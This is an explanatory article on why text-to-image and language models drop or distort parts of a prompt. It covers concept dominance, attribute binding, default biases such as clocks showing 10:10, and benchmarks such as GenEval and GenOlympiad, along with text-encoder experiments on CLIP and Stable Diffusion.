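# Why one part of a prompt can override the rest, and what this shows about how AI models follow specifications

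## What does it mean for one part of a prompt to override another?

A text-to-image model turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture, and a language model turns a prompt into more text. Most prompts ask for several things at once, and both kinds of model sometimes deliver one of them and drop or distort another. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) asked Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image models, for a "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" several times, each from a different random starting point. The images consistently showed the Bavarian castle but rarely included the coaster.

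That request isn't contradictory, since a cork coaster with the castle printed on it, like those sold in souvenir shops, would satisfy all of it. The prompt requires the picture to show both a coaster and Neuschwanstein. A view of the castle against the Alps meets only the second requirement, so it gets no marks if both must be met, although it would get half marks if each were scored separately.

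### How an image model uses a prompt

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion follows. One network, an autoencoder, learns to compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and to expand the grid back into an image. During training, the software adds random noise to these compressed images, and a second network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, commonly over 50 steps, and then the autoencoder expands the result into a full image. A number called the random seed sets the starting noise, so one prompt can produce many different pictures when the seed changes.

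A network called a text encoder receives the prompt as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. In "a blue cat", the embedding of "cat" also carries some information about "blue".

At every denoising step, each region of the developing image draws on these embeddings through cross-attention. The network compares a region's current state with every token and computes a weight for each. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, write the weights as

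M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q comes from the image regions, K comes from the tokens, and d is the length of the vectors under comparison. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of token j in region i. The region then receives an average of the information in the tokens, in proportion to their weights. Hertz and colleagues could make a ball in a picture more or less fluffy by scaling the weights of the single word "fluffy". They also observed that the early steps already settle the structure of the image.

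The softmax makes the weights in each region add up to one, so within a region, more weight for "castle" leaves less for everything else. No such rule runs the other way. As Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, point out, nothing in the mechanism guarantees that every token gets substantial weight in at least one region. A token can come away with almost nothing, and if that happens in the early steps its object will be missing from the picture. (Jeong and Lee trace the castle's advantage to these same early steps.)

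Most systems add a further device, guidance, to make the image follow the text more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without its condition, by deleting the condition at random from some training examples. When the network generates, it makes both predictions and combines them:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with the condition) − w × (prediction without it)

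At w = 0 there is no guidance. Raising w pushes the image away from what the network would have produced without a prompt, and makes the images less varied. In a text-to-image model, the condition is the whole prompt. The formula has no separate term for the coaster, so a larger w strengthens the influence of the prompt as a whole, but not necessarily of each part. Chefer and colleagues note that even with guidance, users often had to reword their prompts extensively to get what they asked for.

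*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the main change in newer generators, which put text tokens and image patches in a single sequence and run attention across all of it in both directions. Cross-attention only carried information from text to image. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses the newer design, with a full vision-language model, which handles both images and text, as its encoder (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). A second family of generators drops denoising and produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) surveys both families.

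### How a language model uses a prompt

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the computation again. The prompt is the start of this sequence, and a condition in it affects the output only by shifting those probabilities.

Sometimes it shifts them too little. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists. The list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. In this kind of error, called overshadowing, the model answers as if the less common condition, here "female", were absent. The result looks much like the missing coaster, but the two may have different causes.

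Both kinds of model are trained in two stages. Pretraining sets the network's parameters using a very large, general dataset. Stable Diffusion was pretrained on captioned images from the LAION dataset, and OLMo on a text corpus called Dolma. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to teach a new concept or style, or to make a language model follow instructions. Either stage could make one concept stronger than another.

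### Four ways to miss a requirement

Neglect is the plainest failure, in which a requested object or attribute is missing from the output, whatever the cause. For the prompt "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", Chefer and colleagues show a Stable Diffusion image with a bowl and no cat. Neglect was common in early models. For *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023), Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues had people check images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 against their prompts. About 21% of the requested objects were missing for a set of simple prompts, and about 37% for prompts from ordinary photo captions.

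Attribute binding means attaching each property to the object it was requested for. In wrong binding, all the objects can be present but have the wrong properties. Rassin and colleagues give the example of "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", which can come out as a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. On their simple prompts, 59% of the attributes appeared on the right object and 69% on a wrong one. These add up to more than 100% because a colour can appear on both, as when a bowl is correctly yellow but the bench behind it is yellow too.

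Leakage is the influence of a word on parts of the output it was not meant to affect. In images that Rassin and colleagues generated from the prompt "a spiky bowl and a green cat", the backgrounds were greenish and there was a spiky plant that the prompt didn't mention. The swapped flamingo colours fit this definition too, so the categories overlap somewhat. Leakage also occurs in language models. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) takes its title from a case in which GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

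The remaining failure can occur with only one object. A default is what a model produces for a feature when the prompt doesn't specify it. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a doctor", which may consistently come out as a man in a white coat. Defaults are unavoidable, since a picture of a doctor has to show some clothes. The failure occurs when the prompt specifies a feature and the default appears anyway.

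Clocks show this well, because advertisers have photographed watches at ten past ten for decades. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks. With no time in the prompt, all three stood at 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models among them for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in digits. Only 34% of the images had all three right, and a quarter of the dials still showed 10:10. The average hides a wide spread: the two GPT 2.5 models drew every requested time, while three others left every dial at 10:10. In a pilot run, the model Seedream 4 4K printed the requested times correctly in the little date windows and left the hands at 10:10. There the request had plainly reached the picture, only not the hands. (That the habit comes from advertising photographs is plausible, but Cazzaniga's design does not test it.)

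This kind of reversion is familiar enough that *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately unnatural scenes, includes a warning about it in its automated judge's instructions.

### Dominance as a change in pass rates

Neglect describes a single image, while dominance describes how two requests affect each other. Request A dominates request B if adding A to the prompt sharply lowers the chance that B is met, while adding B hardly changes the chance that A is met. Testing this requires many images from each of three prompts, one with A alone, one with B alone and one with both. The drop for each request is the share of images that meet it when it appears alone minus the share that meet it when both appear.

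- Loss for B = pass rate of B alone − pass rate of B beside A
- Loss for A = pass rate of A alone − pass rate of A beside B

Dominance of A over B means a large loss for B and a loss for A close to zero. Some invented pass rates make the point:

| Case | Coaster alone | Coaster beside castle | Castle alone | Castle beside coaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 10% | 98% | 97% |
| Inability | 12% | 10% | 98% | 97% |
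| Mutual interference | 90% | 50% | 98% | 55% |

You can't tell the first two rows apart from the combined prompt's pictures alone, because both show a castle nearly every time and a coaster one time in ten. But in the second row, the coaster is usually missing because the model can hardly draw one, with or without a castle in the prompt. In the third row, the two parts of the prompt do conflict, but neither overrides the other.

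A careful experiment would also pair the coaster with something bland, such as a spoon. If the coaster vanishes there too, the model has trouble with any second object, and the problem isn't specific to the castle.

### The DvD score

Jeong and Lee measure dominance with the DvD score, short for "Dominant-vs-Dominated". They show each image to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which acts as judge and answers N yes-or-no questions about each of the two concepts. For a landmark, one question is whether the structure is clearly identifiable as that landmark; for an object, one is whether the object is visible in the image. With C1 for the number of "yes" answers about the supposedly dominant concept and C2 for the number about the other,

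DvD score = C1 × (N − C2) / N² × 100

This score multiplies the share of "yes" answers for the first concept by the share of "no" answers for the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. Jeong and Lee use N = 5. An image with five "yes" answers for the castle and none for the coaster scores 5 × 5 / 25 × 100 = 100. If the coaster gets three "yes" answers instead, the score is 5 × 2 / 25 × 100 = 40, and if it gets four, the score is 20.

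They treat a score above 36 as a sign of dominance and use that threshold to select the 300 prompts of their test set, DominanceBench. The threshold is fairly low. The image that scored 40 exceeds it, although the judge answered "yes" to three of the five questions about the coaster. The threshold is also the upper quartile of scores for "balanced" prompts, whose two concepts normally both appear, so about a quarter of those images reach it too. And the judge answered more generic questions about the balanced images than about the castle-and-coaster kind, so the two sets of scores are less comparable than they seem. The judge seems reasonably accurate. When 17 people labelled 300 images, their majority verdict matched the judge's for 85% of the DominanceBench images and 90% of the balanced ones.

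Low scores are ambiguous in another way. A zero can mean that both concepts are fully present, both are absent, or the coaster displaced the castle. An average of 40 over ten images could come from ten partly formed coasters, or from four images with no coaster and six with a fully formed one.

The larger gap is that the score includes no test of the second concept alone. Jeong and Lee define the losing concept as "strongly suppressed", which implies that it would have appeared without the other concept, but the formula does not measure this. A model that could not draw coasters at all would score 100 on every clear picture of the castle. The score also leaves out how often the castle appears when the prompt does not mention a coaster, so it cannot show that adding the coaster left the castle unaffected. A high DvD score therefore shows only that one concept is present and the other is missing.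 To show dominance, an experimenter would have to prompt the same model for a coaster and for the castle separately, and put the same questions to the judge.

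## How often do current image models still drop part of a prompt?

Current image models seldom drop anything from a short, simple prompt. When people checked images from four 2024 and 2025 models for prompts such as "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", between 95% and 97% of the images met the whole request. Failures are still common when a prompt lists many things, asks for an exact number or arrangement, or contradicts how an object usually looks. Most published tests only count these failures and don't include the separate prompts needed to show dominance.

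### GenEval and its outdated judge

The bus and the microwave come from GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that developers have since used to test many of the major image models. Its 553 prompts fall into six categories: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, the colour of one object, the position of one object relative to another, and colour attribution, where each of two objects has its own colour. To score an image, software uses an object detector to find the objects, then masks the background and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to identify their colours. It compares the boxes around the objects to determine their relative positions. The overall score is the mean of the six category scores.

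Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) measured Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, in *Infinity and Beyond*. The other scores below appear in two reports on newer models, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) and *Mage-Flow* (2026). All scores are percentages.

| Model | One object | Two objects | Count | Colour | Position | Colour attribution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 98 | 66 | 41 | 86 | 11 | 21 | 54 |
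| FLUX.1-dev | 98 | 81 | 74 | 79 | 22 | 45 | 66 |
| GPT Image 1 | 99 | 92 | 85 | 92 | 75 | 61 | 84 |
| Qwen-Image | 99 | 92 | 89 | 88 | 76 | 77 | 87 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 100 | 99 | 79 | 93 | 73 | 78 | 87 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100 | 96 | 71 | 84 | 86 | 65 | 83 |

The last row looks odd because Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's strongest image models, scores below the open model Qwen-Image and seems to count worse than FLUX.1-dev, which is more than a year older.

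The automatic judge is probably part of the reason. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments on GenEval images from eight models and compared them with the automatic scores. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, the automatic score was 2.4 percentage points higher than the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's original Nano Banana, the automatic score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. That model also ranked below two open models, Qwen-Image and Bagel, on the automatic scores, but first with the human judges.

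Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift: the models' pictures changed and the judge didn't. The detector learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector reported a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands, and birds are often in the sky. (This is much like the mistake that GenEval is supposed to catch in image models.)

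Many current systems have a language model expand a short prompt into a detailed description before the image model sees it. With that help, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 96.7% when humans marked the results. If a 2025 model scores that high, the test is too easy to distinguish between the models of late 2026, even with perfect marking.

### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of elements from three to ten. An element is an object, attribute, count or relation. "Two metal toys" has three, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. Templates combine the elements mostly at random, so many scenes are unusual. For half of the benchmark, people marked each element separately, and an image passed only if every element was right. The table gives the percentage of images that passed for each number of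 elements, without prompt rewriting.

| Model | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 48 | 28 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image | 58 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

Each cell is based on about 50 images, so gaps of a few points mean little. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84% of the elements right, but got whole prompts right only 31% of the time. Qwen-Image with rewriting had the best whole-prompt result, at 35.8%.

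Gemini included 99% of the requested objects here, whereas Stable Diffusion 2.1 had included only 55%. Gemini also got 91% of the attributes right, 87% of the actions (such as "chasing"), and 70% of both the counts and the positions. Over three years, the typical error changed from a missing object to a wrong number or arrangement.

Since human marking is expensive, GenEval 2 also has an automatic score, Soft-TIFA. It asks a vision-language model one question per element and records the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer. For N elements, there are two ways to average:

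- Element score = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N
- Prompt score = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

In one FLUX.1-dev image of "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", both counts were wrong and had probabilities close to zero, while the other five elements had probabilities of about 0.99. The element score was 0.71 and the prompt score was 0.01. The prompt score is higher for a correct image than for an incorrect one about 94% of the time, but it tends to be too high compared with human judgments. Gemini's prompt score is 44.6, compared with 31.0 from the human judges.

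*GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports automatic GenEval 2 scores for some later open models. Qwen-Image-2512 scored 29.0, lower than the original Qwen-Image's 33.8, and the small model Z-Image-Turbo scored 31.0. When a second model checked each image against a list of the requirements and rewrote the prompt, for up to five attempts, Qwen-Image-2512's score rose to 70.4 and Z-Image-Turbo's to 63.5, both higher than the score of Google's newer Nano Banana 2. So a low score on a single attempt doesn't mean that the model can't produce the picture.

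### Which failures persist?

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models, none newer than 2024, on 27 kinds of failure, with 25 to 30 prompts for each kind, and people marked the results. Four of the models put colours on the right objects in 93% to 97% of the images, and the fifth did so in 40%. No model scored above 63% on texture or shape. The models succeeded on 18% to 46% of the prompts with a negation, and none succeeded on more than 14% of the prompts that asked for a blend of styles.

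None of the five models got any counting prompt right. FLUX.1-dev, one of the five, scores 74% for counting on GenEval, but that benchmark only tests counts up to four. Hayes and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke failure, so their rates show which requests are hard but don't estimate how often ordinary prompts fail.

The same caution applies to *GenOlympiad*, the benchmark with the newest models. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) assembled 801 prompts, in nine areas, that they expected the best models to fail. One asks for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. Scoring starts with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice, and a single "no" makes the score zero. For the hard questions, the judge usually draws boxes or lines on the image, and a program does the counting or measuring. The judge's verdicts matched the human majority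 on 95% of 365 questions.

The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which a model passes every hard question, and the relaxed score gives partial credit. The three columns for separate areas show strict scores.

| Model | Strict | Relaxed | Text in the image | Quantity and precision | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
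| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 23.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 19.5 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 24.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 27.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-Image line has nearly tripled its strict score since the first version. Some of the remaining failures have little to do with one request overriding another. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. In the area that includes the dice, where the system has to calculate something before it can draw it, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The image model could evidently draw many of those pictures once the language model had worked out what they should contain. In spatial reasoning, however, rewriting the prompts lowered the strict score from 18.4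 to 12.5.

### Prompts that contradict a default

GenOlympiad includes counterfactual prompts, which contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating last place. Every model in the table scores higher on these than it does on average, so prompts that oppose a model's defaults aren't unusually hard by this benchmark's standards. But its nine areas aren't matched for difficulty, and the benchmark has no ordinary version of each scene for comparison.

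*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* makes that comparison. It has 1,092 scenarios with three prompts each. The first follows the real laws of nature or society, the second changes a law and describes what the picture should then show, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to infer the result. Every model, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, scored lower on the second prompt than on the first. One of the two automatic judges gave the open model SANA 1.5 scores of 0.82, 0.35 and 0.23 out of 1 on the three kinds of prompt. Replacing common nouns with equivalent descriptions raised scores on the second kind, as you'd expect if the noun itself leads the model to draw the usual picture.

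The scoring somewhat exaggerates the drop. If a model scores under 0.5 on the ordinary version of a scenario, its counterfactual scores for that scenario are set to zero, while its ordinary score still counts toward the average. Leaving such scenarios out of both averages would be fairer.

A well-known example of a default overriding the prompt is the wine glass, which image models tend to draw partly empty even when asked for a full one. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) uses 100 prompts about full things, from a glass of orange juice to a parking lot, and shows commercial models failing on prompts about the state of an object. Clocks are easier to score because the angles of the hands can be measured. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026)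 tested four older models, up to FLUX.1, and found that fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time. The same models often drew a whole pizza, or a conventional slice, when asked for a particular fraction of one.

In the three-clock experiment described earlier, the 20 current models drew 43% of the dials correctly when the prompts gave the times in digits. A quarter of the dials showed the default 10:10, which accounts for fewer than half of the wrong ones. On another 5% the hour and minute hands were swapped, and most of the rest showed an unrelated time.

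Cazzaniga then tried two other ways of asking. Describing the position of each hand in words did no better than the digits, with 30% of the images fully correct against 34%. Adding a simple drawing of the three dials raised this to 75%. MAI Image 2.5 had left every dial at 10:10 with both kinds of text, and with the drawing it got all nine images right. It could draw the requested times, then, and the written request had failed to make it do so. (Some models also copied the drawing's plain style, which may have made the task easier.)

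A strong default to 10:10 can't be the main problem for Ideogram 4.5. Only 6 of its 27 dials showed 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. It still got none of its nine images right when the time was given in digits, and seven right with the drawing.

Skill at one kind of difficult prompt doesn't guarantee skill at another. GPT 2.5 drew clocks showing every requested time but passes only 15% of GenOlympiad. Nano Banana Pro leads the image models on GenOlympiad, but it got none of its nine clock images right when the prompt gave the time in digits.

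### Do image models have a "fundamental flaw"?

In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue that the design of leading image models has a "fundamental flaw", "an inability to handle logical composition". They say that models that handle negation, counting and spatial relations accurately one at a time fail badly when a prompt combines them. They give three causes: training data contain almost no negations, attention uses continuous weights, which suit discrete logic poorly, and the usual metrics reward plausible pictures over correct ones. They conclude that scaling won't fix the problem.

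Some image models still ignore instructions to leave something out, but at least one now mostly follows them. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) studies objects that a prompt mentions but that shouldn't be visible. In prompts about someone's state of mind, GPT-Image-1.5 drew the object 89% of the time. That fell to 14% when the researchers added a sentence saying that the object should not appear. Five open models did not follow the same sentence.

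Scaling has helped with spatial relations too. Shahabadi and colleagues compared the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of one model, Infinity. The larger version scored 58% on GenEval's position category, up from 27%, and 77% on colour attribution, up from 59%. Scores in other categories on a second benchmark barely changed, so these results don't show that size alone would be enough.

The survey gives stronger evidence about combinations of elements. Pass rates would fall on longer prompts even if errors were independent, so the fall alone isn't evidence of interference. But if each element of the flamingo prompt passed at Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's average rate for its kind, and errors were independent, the whole prompt would pass about 22% of the time (0.70² × 0.91³ × 0.99³ × 0.87 × 0.70, for two counts, three attributes, three objects, one action and one position). The actual rate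 at ten elements was 4%. For "two metal toys", the same calculation gives 63%, close to the actual 58% at three elements. Four per cent is only about two images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the parts of a long prompt interfere with each other.

GenEval's judge rejected correct pictures, the opposite of the error described in the survey, although Soft-TIFA's prompt score does tend to be too generous. Overall, the newer results fit better with models that are seriously unreliable but improving than with models that have a fixed inability to follow prompts. They are weaker evidence about the survey's claim that attention is the wrong architecture, because the best systems are closed and outsiders can't tell how much of the work a language model does before image generation starts.

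### Which tests could reveal dominance?

GenEval gives a rough baseline: leading models draw a single object 99% or 100% of the time. If an object is missing from a two-object prompt, the model probably failed at combining the objects, not at drawing the missing one. But the score doesn't record which object was missing. FineGRAIN assigns each prompt one type of failure and marks it pass or fail, which sorts errors by type but doesn't identify their cause. In GenOlympiad, a missing object and a miscounted one can both score zero.

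The clock experiment and the three-level scenarios better distinguish failures caused by a default from those caused by general inability, because both include a version of the prompt without the conflict. Neither tests whether one requested object overrides another. Jeong and Lee's DominanceBench does, but it doesn't test each object alone.

The element-by-element marks that Kamath and colleagues collected could fill part of this gap. For any two kinds of object, you could count how often the first appears without the second, and the reverse. A strong imbalance would suggest that one dominates the other. However, their published tables average over all pairs. Every prompt in GenEval 2 also has at least three elements, so you would still need new images to find out how often each object appears when the prompt asks for nothing else.

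## Is the link between attribute and object lost when the prompt is encoded?

The text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion weakens the link between an attribute and its object but doesn't erase it. Researchers have corrected many wrong colours by changing only the encoder's output. Such changes do much less to restore missing objects, which seem to disappear mostly at a later stage.

### How CLIP learns

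Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP, the matching model that also identifies colours in GenEval. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each summarises its whole input in a single embedding. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images, in batches. For every image j and caption k in a batch, the software computes

S(j, k) = cosine similarity of image embedding j and caption embedding k

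and adjusts both encoders so that each image is more similar to its own caption than to the others, and each caption to its own image.

Suppose an image shows a yellow submarine and a blue bus (an example from Gurung et al., 2025). If the other captions in the batch are about weddings and pasta, the word "submarine" is enough to identify the right caption. The encoders would need to record which vehicle is yellow only if the batch also contained "a blue submarine and a yellow bus", and captions that similar are rare in web data. An unordered list of words (a "bag of words") is therefore enough to match the image to its caption.

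Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, checked this by shuffling the words in two standard collections of captions. Most models still matched the images and captions almost as well as before. They also did so when the researchers cut the images into nine pieces and rearranged them.

### Tests with rearranged captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets of two images and two captions. The captions in each set use the same words in a different order. In one set, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second describes a shopping cart in a tree. A model earns the text score for a set if it prefers the right caption for each image, the image score if it prefers the right image for each caption, and the group score if it does both.

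| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

CLIP can do worse than guessing because a model that rates the same image higher for both captions always fails the image test. Winoground also tests more than binding, since some captions involve wordplay, like "it starts with Z and ends with A" for a zebra.

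Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger test with 28,748 cases about attributes. Each case pairs an image with two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same caption with the adjectives swapped. CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That score may overstate how well it binds attributes to objects, since a model could reject an "open cat" without using the image. Another model, BLIP, scored 88%, so the weakness wasn't universal even in 2022. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions as wrong answers, its score rose to 71%, which supports the idea that ordinary training does too little to make it learn binding.

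A poor matching score could mean that the embeddings lack the link, or that they contain it in a form the similarity score doesn't pick up. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this with simple scenes of coloured shapes. They trained a linear classifier to read the colour of a given object, such as the cube, from a single CLIP embedding. It was right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions, with eight colours to choose from. They then left both encoders unchanged and learned one matrix A to multiply the text embedding:

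similarity = (image embedding) · A(text embedding)

With the matrix, CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 95% of the time, up from 58%.

The result for captions is less impressive than it looks, because a text encoder that the researchers trained to act as a bag of words still scored 85% with the same kind of classifier. Gains were also smaller on real photographs, where the matrix raised CLIP's score on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test only from 63% to 69%. Still, the embeddings clearly contain more information than the matching score reflects.

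This matters for image generation because Stable Diffusion multiplies each token's embedding by matrices learned in its own training, rather than using CLIP's similarity score. In principle, those matrices could recover the link much as A does. You have to change the embeddings and look at the resulting images to find out whether they do.

### What the Magnet study changed

Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP's text encoder uses one-directional attention, in which each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The formula is the one for cross-attention with a mask M added:

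softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d), where M is 0 for the token itself and earlier tokens, and −∞ for later ones

The −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so in "a red chair and a blue cup", the embedding of "chair" can't contain any "blue", which comes later. The embedding of "cup" can contain some "blue", but also some "red" and some "chair".

An end-of-text token follows the words, and its embedding can contain information from all of them. CLIP's training compares only this embedding with the image, so it doesn't train the word embeddings directly. Stable Diffusion pads the prompt to 77 tokens with more copies of the end-of-text token. For the prompt "red chair", 73 of the 77 embeddings are padding.

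Zhuang and colleagues first measured how much a colour changes these embeddings, using 60 objects and seven colours. The embedding of "chair" changed by similar amounts whichever colour came before it. For "sheep", the change differed greatly between "black" and "white", and the result for "blue apple" differed clearly from those for apples of other colours. This effect, which they call attribute bias, was strongest for objects with a typical colour, such as bananas, and weaker in the end-of-text embedding than in the nouns. So the embeddings already contain something like a default colour before image generation begins.

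They then generated images from a mixture of embeddings, some taken from a prompt with the colour, such as "blue apple", and others from the same prompt without it. They always kept the embedding of the colour word itself.

| Object word from | End-of-text and padding from | Typical result for an unusual colour |
|---|---|---|
| "blue apple" | "blue apple" | Colour present, but the image looks painted or distorted |
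| "apple" | "blue apple" | Much the same |
| "blue apple" | "apple" | Realistic image, colour often missing |
| "apple" | "apple" | Realistic image, colour missing |

The colour evidently reaches the picture largely through the tokens after the words. The noun contributes too, since "green car" and "red cat" kept their colours in the third arrangement but lost them in the fourth.

Later padding embeddings differ more and more from the end-of-text embedding, and the difference grows faster for "blue apple" than for "red chair". When Zhuang and colleagues kept the colour only in later blocks of padding, it was faint or missing in the image. The colour appeared properly when they kept it in the block that starts with the end-of-text token. When a prompt names two objects, the padding also mixes them up. For a bird and a car, the two nouns drew attention from separate regions of the image, while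 the padding tokens drew attention from both. In one image with a missing sheep, the padding mostly represented the car that did appear.

These experiments rely on a few example images, not on counts. They also always moved the end-of-text token together with the padding next to it, so they can't show which of the two matters. *Padding Tone* (2025) separates them for two later models, Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. Replacing the padding with blank padding made almost no difference. Keeping only the end-of-text embedding and blanking everything else gave a score of 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, against 0.33 for the full prompt. The end-of-text token may therefore cause most of the effect that the Magnet study attributes to padding. But those scores measure CLIP's similarity between image and prompt, which barely changes when a colour is swapped, so they show that the end-of-text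 token carries the general content but not whether it keeps each colour with its object.

### Adding the right colour to the noun

The correction that gives Magnet its name changes only the embeddings of the nouns. Take a prompt with a blue banana and yellow stickers. Two vectors describe what each colour does to "banana":

- v⁺ = "banana" as encoded in "blue banana" − "banana" as encoded alone
- v⁻ = "banana" as encoded in "yellow banana" − "banana" as encoded alone

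The new embedding is the old one + αv⁺ − βv⁻, which pulls the banana towards blue and away from yellow. The strengths depend on ω, the cosine similarity between the end-of-text embedding and the last padding embedding for "blue banana":

α = e^(0.6 − ω) and β = 1 − ω²

If the padding has drifted far and ω is 0.5, α is about 1.11 and β is 0.75. At ω = 0.7, α falls to about 0.90 and β to about 0.51. An encoder with a strong bias poorly represents how "blue" changes a banana, so the method averages each vector over five nouns with similar embeddings.

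People checked ten images for each of 240 prompts with two coloured objects. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Method | Requested objects present | Colour right, if present | Present with right colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.8% | 59.1% | 39% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 84.6% | 66.2% | 56% |
| Magnet | 68.6% | 74.0% | 51% |

Attend-and-Excite, the method of Chefer and colleagues, adjusts the image during generation so that every object gets attention, and leaves the text embeddings unchanged. It restored far more missing objects than Magnet but corrected fewer colours. Zhuang and colleagues report that Magnet adds only 2.9% to the running time, but it still failed on strongly biased objects such as broccoli.

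Magnet's success shows that the encoder's output affects binding, but it doesn't show that the encoder had lost the link, because Magnet uses a separate grammar program to work out which colour belongs to which noun.

### Does the first-named object win?

One-directional attention treats the objects in a prompt unequally, since a later noun can absorb an earlier one but not the reverse. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, looked for the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 400 prompts of the form "a cat and a dog" with pairs from 17 animals. Only the first-named animal appeared in 46% of the images, and only the second in 20%. Both appeared in 12%, and most of the rest contained a blend of the two. When the researchers reversed each prompt and kept the same random seed, the advantage moved to the animal that now came first (47% against 22%). So the position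 mattered, not just the animals. (An object detector did the counting, and it agreed with people on 81% of the images.)

They then hid some of the embeddings from the image model or replaced them.

| Embeddings | Both animals | Only the first | Only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12% | 46% | 20% |
| "and a dog" hidden | 1% | 89% | 2% |
| "a cat and" hidden | 3% | 3% | 82% |
| All five words hidden | 3% | 33% | 42% |
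| "dog" replaced by its embedding from "a photo of a dog" | 7% | 44% | 30% |

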